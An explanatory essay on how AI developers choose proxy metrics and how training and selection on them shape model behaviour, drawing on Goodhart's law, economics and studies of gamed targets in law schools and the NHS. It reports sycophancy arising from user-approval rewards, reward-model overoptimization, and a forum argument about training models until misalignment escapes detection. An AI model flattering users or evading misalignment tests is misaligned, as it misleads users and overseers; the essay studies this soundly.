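# How AI companies choose internal metrics, and what their models end up optimizing

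## How a number comes to steer a model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use numbers to guide their work. Researchers compare versions of a model by their test scores, a training program gives points for good answers, analysts count returning users, and managers set thresholds that a model must meet before release. Hardly any of these numbers directly measures what the company wants, which may be a helpful and honest assistant, or a profitable one. Such a number is a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure directly. It becomes a target when people or a training process earn rewards for moving it. It then tends to become a worse measure, according to the adage known as Goodhart's law.

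### From trial runs to launch

Before training a large model, developers use small trial runs to choose the training texts, their proportions and the model's internal design, because training the full model several times would be too expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The team works mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data, code and intermediate models, so the record of their decisions is unusually full.

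*The Smol Training Playbook* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, tested changes while developing SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The engineers' rule was to change nothing without a test. In the main set-up, they trained a one-billion-parameter model for a day and a half on eight processors, then scored it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. One of these, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. The team ran more than 100 trials, which together with debugging used 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. The results can be counterintuitive. For example, the engineers warn that training on scientific papers doesn't produce a stronger model and can even hurt small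 ones, so a team that follows the scores has reason to leave many of the papers out.

The deciding number can be several steps away from anything a user would notice. On many maths, coding and multiple-choice benchmarks, a small model does no better than guessing, so Ettinger and colleagues measured how much probability it gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. That is a proxy for a benchmark score, which is a proxy for ability. They also dropped benchmarks that were too noisy to guide a choice. *Olmix* (2026) describes the method for mixing Olmo 3's training data, in which the developers make much of the decision by calculation. They train small models on different mixtures of text, score each on a range of tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the scores from the proportions. Then they calculate the best proportions, with a penalty for straying far from the natural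 ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that at the largest companies, a data team usually picks the data recipe and recommends it to a separate team that trains the full model. They found that a small model's ranking of two versions of a public dataset reversed when they slightly increased the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model). Across 23 recipes, using a far smaller learning rate than usual brought the small model's ranking close to that of a larger, carefully tuned one, with a correlation above 0.95. For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained 1,050 models to test how well small runs predict the results of larger ones.

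After this first training, on trillions of words of general text, the model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how it answers and behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a large company does this. The model first learns to imitate good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

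The weights matter as much as the signals. In an invented example, two signals, accuracy and user approval, are each scored from 0 to 1. A blunt, correct answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering, sloppier one gets 0.6 and 0.8. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.66. If accuracy counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed. Presumably post-training researchers set these weights, but OpenAI does not say who approves them.

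Training produces several candidate models, and someone has to choose between them. For one stage of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues ran four learning rates in parallel and spent roughly 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming versions. Later they extended their best reinforcement-learning run by 21 days. At this stage, the researchers who trained the candidates usually make the choice, and they look mostly at offline evaluations, which are tests run before real users see a model. OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to users. Its experienced staff also talk with each candidate, which the company calls "vibe checks".

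A promising candidate then goes to a small share of real users in an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers users prefer side by side, and usage patterns. Product managers and analysts typically read these results alongside the researchers, often on an internal display of metrics called a dashboard. Many online companies also have a north-star metric, the one number they tell staff to put first, and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while another metric improves. A chatbot company might choose weekly returning users as its north star and complaint rate as a guardrail.

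Senior staff typically decide whether to launch a model. A launch-blocking measure is a test result that can stop a release, rather than one that staff only record. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that its blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts served more to track progress. It promised to make such behaviour a blocking concern after withdrawing a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that trusting measurements over gut checks is central to how researchers and engineers work. If he is right, when no test exists for a flaw, the only objections to it come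 from a few uneasy testers.

After the launch, managers decide which numbers the teams should move in the next quarter. Very little about this is public. Lambert sees competition pushing companies towards user retention, the share of users who keep coming back. But after talking to leading people who train model behaviour at several companies, he also reports that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Both could be true, because a product team's retention goal could still affect the model through the A/B test used to choose between candidate models.

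### Training and selection

A metric can affect a model's behaviour through training, where the score changes the model directly, or through selection, where staff leave each version unchanged and keep only the one with the best score. Selection can spread a trait even if nobody trained for it.

Suppose a company makes eight versions of a chatbot that differ only in chance details of their training. On average they open 10% of their answers with praise for the user, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The company ignores praise and picks the version with the highest rate of returning users. Suppose also that usefulness and praise vary independently and affect that rate equally. The best of eight random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Since praise is one of two equal factors, the winner's praise rate is on average 1.42 divided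 by √2, or about one standard deviation, above the mean, which is about 12% of its answers. If the next eight versions start from that winner and vary as widely, the best of them will reach about 14%. After five releases the figure is near 20%, even though no reward signal included praise and no engineer trained for it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of pressure on single answers. A large reward model played the part of the human judges, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimized answers against a small model's score in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by "best-of-n", which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is pure selection, since the language model itself never changes. With both methods the large model's score first rose and then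 fell as the optimization went further. For best-of-n the true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d is the distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on how good the small reward model is. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and selecting harder than that lowers it. d² is about 1.2 when selecting from eight answers and about 5.9 when selecting from 1,000. The formula may not carry over from answers to whole models, but if it does, choosing one of eight candidates is fairly mild selection.

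Later work makes the two routes look more alike. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that optimizing against a reward model behaves much like using noisy feedback to pick the best of many random draws. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the distance the model may move, up to a ceiling that depends on the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had AI agents write algorithms that find patterns in DNA, a very different task from releasing a chatbot. In seven of ten set-ups, having an agent revise its work after feedback did no better than having it start fresh repeatedly and keeping the best attempt.

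Picking the top-scoring version of a model also inflates the score. That version is partly better and partly lucky with the particular test questions, and the luck doesn't carry over to new ones. For that reason, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) chooses among saved versions of a model on one set of questions and judges the choice on another. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can improve the software around an AI agent. In 115 of 162 runs, the final candidate's score on the held-out test was lower than the best score during the search. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of tasks, and the data cannot separate that from overfitting.

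Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, argue that using a metric to select models is still much safer than training on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example in which one in ten of a company's training ideas produces an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If the company trains on the test, it will mostly make misalignment undetectable rather than remove it, and a model that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If it keeps the test out of training and discards every model that fails, the chance is 50%, because out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass.

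The arithmetic is right, but it assumes fresh, independent attempts, and companies seldom work that way. They start from the last release and let its scores guide what they try next. The post acknowledges this, and that developers can overfit to a held-out test, but argues that overfitting is much less of a problem in practice. A poor test also helps little. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, some better used in training and others held in reserve. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that developers who keep finding a bad trait and adjusting may end up training against something very similar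 to their own tests. A single choice among a few independent candidates probably optimizes for a number much less strongly than training on it does, but the difference shrinks over many releases, each built on the last winner.

### What outsiders can see

Open developers document the early stages best. The Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face have published their benchmarks and much of what their experiments cost, but neither runs a mass-market chatbot, so their reports contain little about A/B tests or retention goals.

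Large commercial developers publish mostly at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the pre-release tests and rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Another Anthropic card covers reports from pilot use and an automated audit that checks for misleading answers, among other things. In 2025, Anthropic described its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard than Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders can learn much less from such cards about the candidates a developer rejected than about the model it released.

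Companies rarely publish full lists of their internal metrics and weights. Even when OpenAI explained the withdrawn update and named a user-feedback signal it had added to the reward, it did not publish the signal's weight or any figures from the A/B tests. Audits by outside researchers and journalists' interviews with staff fill some of the gaps. Experiments on smaller models can show that a metric can distort behaviour, but not whether it did so in a particular product.

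## Theories of what happens when a measure becomes a target

Economists and social scientists studied what happens when measures become targets long before anyone trained a language model, mostly in central banks, schools and police departments. Some of their theories describe people manipulating a measure, while others explain how people can draw wrong conclusions from it even when everyone is honest, because managers searched too hard for a high score or because the measure left out something that mattered.

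### Goodhart and Campbell

In the early 1970s many central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply. They could measure it in several ways, such as cash alone or cash plus various bank deposits, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. Economists at the Bank of England had some grounds for confidence, because an earlier study cited in Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* had concluded that equations linking money to income explained past movements well enough to guide policy.

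By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank, recalls that he expected some deterioration after the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures governments had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any regularity seen in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn StrathernSupplied the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

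Goodhart meant the remark as a joke, and he says it rested on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. He later reasoned that people who face a target have a reason to change what they do, so a pattern from before the target no longer holds. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. Goodhart thinks his law is somewhat broader, because the authorities who set the target change their behaviour too. They want to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. The law predicts that the pattern will weaken, but not how fast or how far.

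Part of the breakdown may also come from how the measure was chosen. If a central bank compares several measures and picks the one that has looked steadiest, some of that steadiness is probably luck and would fade even if nobody reacted to the target.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, republished 1979), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The second law matters more to anyone who depends on the activity, because a school with inflated test scores may also have worse teaching.

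His examples show both kinds of damage. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could do this by failing to record complaints, which distorted only the statistic. They could also do it by getting more confessions, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to its questions. They argued that raising scores on that test was what the contract required. In the Soviet Union, a nail factory had reason to make only its largest nails if its target was total weight, and only its smallest if its target was the number of nails.

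Campbell's evidence, which he admitted was mostly anecdotal, does support his view that achievement tests can be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence but lose their value once scores become the goal. If he is right, a test's validity depends on whether people are trying to raise scores on it. A benchmark that predicted usefulness well among models whose developers ignored it may predict it much less well among models whose developers spent a year trying to raise their scores.

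The pressure to corrupt a measure should depend on what is at stake. Campbell noted that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, which had elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He recommended outside evaluators, one of whom had uncovered the cheating in Texarkana. He also recommended using several imperfect indicators together, though he noted that another writer doubted this would help. Finally, he wanted evaluators to collect the judgements of staff and clients systematically. If these contradicted the numbers, he would treat the numbers as suspect until somebody understood why. A company that followed this rule would hold back a model that had excellent scores but that its experienced testers disliked, until it understood why.

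### Rewarding one task and hoping for another

A target can do harm even when nobody manipulates the measure. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for research. Professors may then neglect teaching without cheating or misunderstanding what the university wants. Kerr assumes only that people find out what is rewarded and do more of it, and he predicts that they will neglect the rest.

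He advised rewarding the behaviour one hopes for. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), later research on accounting and management control increasingly reduced this advice to the design of bonus schemes, as though measuring and paying for a behaviour were enough to get it, and overlooked the other ways companies influence their staff.

In a simple model, a team divides 10 units of effort between a quality that its managers measure, such as how many questions a chatbot answers correctly, and one that they don't, such as whether it admits when it is unsure. The value of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. The total value is the sum of the two.

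| Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Measured value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the team starts from an even split and moves all its effort to the measured quality, the measured part rises by 41% and the total falls by 29%. A dashboard that displays only the measured part would show the gain but not the loss. Most of the loss comes from moving the last unit of effort, which adds 5% to the measured part and cuts the total by 21%. A team that started with two units of effort on the measured quality and eight on the unmeasured one would at first improve its total under the same pressure. Whether a target helps or harms therefore depends on how a team currently splits its effort, which can differ between teams and change from one year to the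 next.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do about this. In their model a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only noisy signals of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the signals. The worker dislikes risk, so a bonus based on a noisy signal has a cost for both sides. When the employer can measure the first of two tasks but not the second, and the worker does some of each, the best bonus rate on the first is

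α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other more burdensome, and negative if it makes the other easier. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

Even when a measure has no noise, the best bonus rate can be zero if the tasks compete for effort. Suppose the measurement is perfect, so σ² is zero and the denominator is one, and extra effort on either task is worth 1. If the tasks don't compete, the best bonus rate is 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the rate falls to 0.5. If C₁₂ equals C₂₂, which happens when every hour spent on one task is taken from the other, the best rate is zero. The employer should then pay a fixed wage and ignore the measure, because any bonus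 would pull effort away from the task it doesn't cover. If the tasks help each other, the best rate is higher than 1.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why contracts for remodelling a home seldom contain a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and the finishing date is easy to check. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can monitor their quality, and commercial contracts often do reward punctuality. Fast-food chains show a similar pattern. Franchisees of McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. In the theory, it is safe to give franchisees strong sales incentives because they also own the restaurant's long-term value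 and have a reason to protect it. These cases are consistent with the model but don't rule out other explanations.

The argument for fixed pay assumes that workers enjoy working up to a point, so they will do a reasonable amount of an unrewarded task if asked. That may be true of many engineers, but reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent. If the reward signal omits a quality, an AI model keeps that quality only to the extent that earlier training put it there and later training happens not to disturb it.

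They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A chatbot company could try this by making one team responsible for coding ability and another for tone and honesty. This would work less well than in a factory, because both teams are changing the same model and the coding team's training can undo the other team's work.

### Goals with missing parts

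*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with a machine that optimizes only its stated objective. A person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in that objective. The machine changes the world step by step to raise the included attributes, within a limit on resources. Because the objective gives no weight to the other attributes, the machine takes resources from them whenever those resources would help raise the included ones.

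One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they have the machine maximize only the first two, which are easier to measure. No value can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the machine shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when each value is 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The score that the designers see, revenue plus engagement, rises from 2 to 10 to about 14, so it doesn't show that the total has started to fall.

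The loss can be much larger in the general case. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum. Under two conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute eventually lowers the person's welfare below any given level. The first condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less extra benefit for the resources it takes. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. The effort example fails the second condition because the unmeasured quality cannot drop below zero, so the loss stops at 29%. Whether a real product's losses are similarly limited depends on how bad the neglected quality can get. Users can presumably live with even the dullest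 writing style, but the harm from encouraging a user's delusions may have no tolerable limit.

The theorem assumes a fixed objective and unlimited optimization, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing either assumption helps. One solution is to make the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. Companies do something similar with guardrail metrics, but these protect only the attributes somebody thought to list. The other solution is to keep revising the objective so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as one group of attributes still matters more than the rest, but only if the machine doesn't waste resources and people review the objective often enough to keep up with the changes the machine makes. A team that trains a new candidate every week and reconsiders its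 metrics every quarter could easily break that last condition.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, showed that a proxy can fail even without a trade-off or somebody with a reason to misbehave, one or the other of which the theories so far involve. They imagine a single decision-maker, the "regulator", who cannot observe the true goal and so acts on a metric. They list four ways this goes wrong: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

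Regressional failure occurs when a metric equals the goal plus random noise, because choosing the highest score selects for both. Suppose a company tests 27 candidate models, the number of variants Meta privately tried on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. The best of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 2.8 points better than the average candidate. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread in scores, so on average half of that lead, about 1.4 points, comes from noise.

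Luck's share of the lead depends on how noisy the test is rather than on the number of candidates. It would still be half with eight candidates or a thousand, although the lead would be larger with a thousand. If the noise had half the spread of true quality, luck would account for only a fifth of the lead.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this failure as the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the test is can discount the scores. Here the company should halve every candidate's lead. This makes its estimates more accurate but doesn't change the ranking, so the company still releases the same model. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) argues that even weak optimization for a measure makes people more likely to miss their real target. This seems too strong for ordinary noise. On average, the winner is worse than its score suggests but still 1.4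 points better than a candidate picked at random.

If the noise is replaced with a trait that raters like, such as flattery, and that trait varies as much as quality and independently of it, the winner's lead still consists of 1.4 points from quality and 1.4 from the other source. With random noise, the lead would shrink to about 1.4 points on a fresh test and the company would notice, but with flattery it stays at 2.8 because the model also flatters the second group of raters, and later the customers. The repeated result may even reassure the company. To find the problem, it needs a measurement that flattery cannot influence, such as checking the answers against known facts.

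How much this matters depends on how flattery affects users. If it is harmless, they still get a model that is 1.4 points better than average. If each point of flattery harms them as much as a point of quality helps them, choosing the top scorer brings no benefit on average, and if it harms them more, the company would do better to choose at random. Manheim and Garrabrant would class a trait like this with regressional failures, because it affects the metric and the decision-maker has ignored it. That makes sense statistically, but the difference between luck and flattery matters to a company because retesting removes only the luck.

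Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Among typical chatbot answers, longer ones may well be more helpful, but a company that kept rewarding length would end up with answers too long for users to finish. *Embedded Agency* describes this type as especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little or no warning. A company's past experience with a metric is then a poor guide, since all of it comes from ordinary cases.

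El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome also depends critically on how common very large gaps between the metric and the goal are. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. Suppose, for example, that one candidate model in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program that gives it an enormous score. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 27 candidates has less than a 3% chance of choosing one that triggered the bug. With 5,000 candidates the chance is over 99%, and the chosen model will be of only average quality, or worse if the bug tends to favour bad answers. With such errors, a more thorough search gives a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases in which the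 goal and the error are not independent, which is probably more realistic.

In causal failure, the decision-maker raises the metric without advancing the goal. The simplest example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. A subtler one is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Their scores on two different tests then agree less, because the pupils differ less in test-taking skill, which affects both scores. This kind of failure can happen when a model is trained on a metric, but not when the metric is only used to choose among finished models.

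Adversarial failure requires other people with their own goals, and it covers most of what Campbell described. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* recounts how the authorities in French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's first version of the list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure isn't what Goodhart was talking about. The second point seems historically right, since Goodhart's law was about people who respond to control, and a noisy test misleads even when nobody knows about it. The categories also overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. They are useful in practice because they call for different remedies. For example, keeping the test questions secret makes it harder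 for people to prepare for them, but doesn't stop raters from rewarding a trait they like.

### When a proxy works well

None of these theories implies that companies should stop measuring. In the example with 27 candidates, choosing by a test that is half noise still brings about 70% of the improvement that a perfect test would. If errors are modest and random, a company should choose the top scorer but expect its true performance to be lower than its score.

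A measure is also fairly safe to target when the easiest way to raise it is to do what it stands for. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, strong incentives suit work whose important parts can all be measured, or whose unmeasured parts benefit from effort on the measured ones. Coding may come close to this in some respects, since a programmer usually has to understand a program to make it pass a thorough set of tests. Warmth in conversation fits less well, because a model can get a higher rating from a user by being kind or by saying something pleasing but false.

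When a company has neglected something, measuring it for the first time and rewarding improvement will probably help, as it did for the team that began with a split of two and eight. It is harder to know when to stop, because in both the effort example and the recommendation service, results are best at a point in the middle, and the metric looks equally good on either side of it. Gao and his colleagues could locate that point in their reward model experiments because they used a second model's scores as the true measure. A company with only its proxy has nothing to compare it against.

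### Who chooses the measure

Most of the formal models have one decision-maker with one goal, who wants to measure the right thing but can't. The decision-maker is a regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant, an employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom, and a single human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. An AI company contains researchers, product managers, safety staff, salespeople and executives, who want partly different things and whose budgets and promotions may depend on which metric the company adopts. A product team might argue for weekly returning users as the north-star metric because it knows how to raise that number, and might also sincerely believe that returning users are satisfied users. If the safety team disagrees, these models don't describe the argument that follows.

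The older, less mathematical texts come closer to this. Goodhart noticed that authorities like to declare success. Campbell wrote at length about administrators who resist evaluation of their programmes because they will be judged by the results, and who promise too much to get funding. He warned that they can sabotage a study that threatens their careers. One of Kerr's explanations for misdirected rewards is hypocrisy, where the people in charge are getting the behaviour they want and only say that they hoped for something else.

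Kerr's point implies that whether a measure has failed depends on what the people who chose it wanted. If a company announces that it cares about users' well-being, rewards its teams for retention and gets a chatbot that people find hard to leave, Manheim and Garrabrant would see a proxy that diverged from its goal. For an executive who wanted retention from the beginning, the proxy worked. The chatbot and the dashboard can be the same either way, but a better measure of well-being would help only if the company wanted well-being, because an executive who wanted retention would have little reason to adopt it.

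## Field studies of rankings and targets in law schools, hospitals and newsrooms

The theories predict that people will distort a number once it becomes a target, but not by how much. Researchers have tried to find out in workplaces that had been judged by a published number for years. Law schools, hospitals and newsrooms differ from AI companies, but they have let outsiders watch staff at work or check the figures against other records, which few AI companies have allowed.

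### The law school ranking

An outside magazine, *U.S. News & World Report*, produces the rankings that came to dominate American law schools. It first ranked the schools in 1987 and has done so every year since 1990. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), an article by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, and their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) describe how the schools responded. Espeland and Sauder drew on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, according to the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. One dean compared the rankings to a cockroach infestation, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

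They studied reactivity, the change in people's behaviour that comes from being measured. They traced much of it to commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. In the years they studied, U.S. News based 40% of a school's score on surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25% on selectivity, 20% on graduates' jobs and exam results, and 15% on resources such as teaching staff and libraries. On this scale, the difference between a school that trained lawyers for poor rural counties and one that trained them for Wall Street became a few points. Anything outside the formula, such as good teaching, counted only if it affected something inside it.

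Ranks also magnify small gaps. Suppose 31 schools are spread evenly over ten points of the overall score, and entrants' test scores count for 12.5% of it. A school that raises its test component by nine points out of 100 gains 1.1 points overall and passes three rivals. If those rivals make the same improvement, the order of the four schools doesn't change, though all of them have spent resources on improving.

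A small gap in the rankings can become a real one through a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a school drops a few places, perhaps by chance, some strong applicants go elsewhere, and the next year's entrants have lower scores. The reputation surveys add to this because they ask deans to rate many schools they barely know, and last year's ranking is one of the few pieces of information the deans have. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found statistical support for part of this argument in *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), where a school's rank affected both applicants' decisions and the school's own admissions.

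Deans moved money towards what the ranking formula counted. Some shifted scholarships from students who needed financial help to applicants with high test scores, and many schools mailed glossy brochures to the people who filled in the reputation surveys. Admissions officers came under pressure to prefer high scorers to applicants with other strengths, as the Russell Sage Foundation notes in its summary of the book.

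This pressure was uneven because U.S. News used the median test score, the score of the middle student. In a class of 201, a school that wants a median of 165 needs 101 students with at least that score, and the other 100 scores make no difference. An applicant with 164 therefore hurts the median as much as one with 145. A school can still admit up to 100 people below 165, including some with low scores and remarkable lives, but the applicant with 164 is competing for the same places.

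The ranking also changed some jobs. Career advisers told Espeland and Sauder that they spent much of their time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs, because a graduate who didn't reply could lower the school's employment rate. That left less time for advising students or getting to know employers.

Some schools went further and gamed the formula, raising the number without improving what it stood for. They hired their own unemployed graduates for short periods that included the date of the employment count. They moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes that the formula ignored, or admitted them as transfer students in the second year. Some asked professors to take leave in spring, because U.S. News calculated the student-teacher ratio in autumn.

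These interviews are good evidence of how the ranking affected schools, but weaker evidence of how much. Nearly every accredited law school had a rank, so there was no comparison group. Deans who hate a ranking may also blame it for choices they would have made anyway. But the accounts came from people in different jobs at many schools, and several of the tricks, such as managing whether professors were away in October or in March, are hard to explain except as responses to the formula.

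Several publications rank business schools, each by a different method. In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland argued that this weakened the influence of any single ranking, since a school that did badly in one could point to another. Law schools had no comparable alternative to the U.S. News ranking. Yale Law School had come first in it every time for three decades when it announced in 2022 that it would stop taking part, so it presumably risked less by withdrawing than a school in 60th place would have. U.S. News continued to rank Yale using public data.

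### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the Department of Health published annual ratings of the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Each organisation received between zero and three stars, based on about 50 targets and indicators. The best gained more freedom from central control, while a hospital manager who missed a waiting-time target could lose their job. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared this system of "targets and terror" with Soviet planning. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a wise factory director beat his target by 5% but never by 25%.

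The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Since 1996 ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. In March 2003 almost no patient in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the countries without star ratings, the share of patients on the list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

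Officially, 96% of patients left emergency departments within four hours in 2004–05, but in a survey only 77% said that they had. Patients may have misjudged the time, but the health inspectorate also found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times. In accurate records, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes, apparently because staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as just under eight. The services also disagreed about what counted as a life-threatening emergency, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in this category and others more than half.

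Hospitals also gamed their targets. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entering, which could leave no ambulance free for the next call. Others met a target for moving patients from trolleys into beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. At one large hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to a parliamentary report that Bevan and Hood cite, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

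Bevan and Hood had to piece this evidence together from inquiries and spot checks, because nobody audited the data systematically. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. They suspected that the government preferred not to look for gaming, since ministers wanted to report success as much as managers did. So when a hospital reported that it had met its targets, central government could not tell whether all was well, unmeasured care had suffered, staff had technically met the target while defeating its purpose, or someone had made up the figures.

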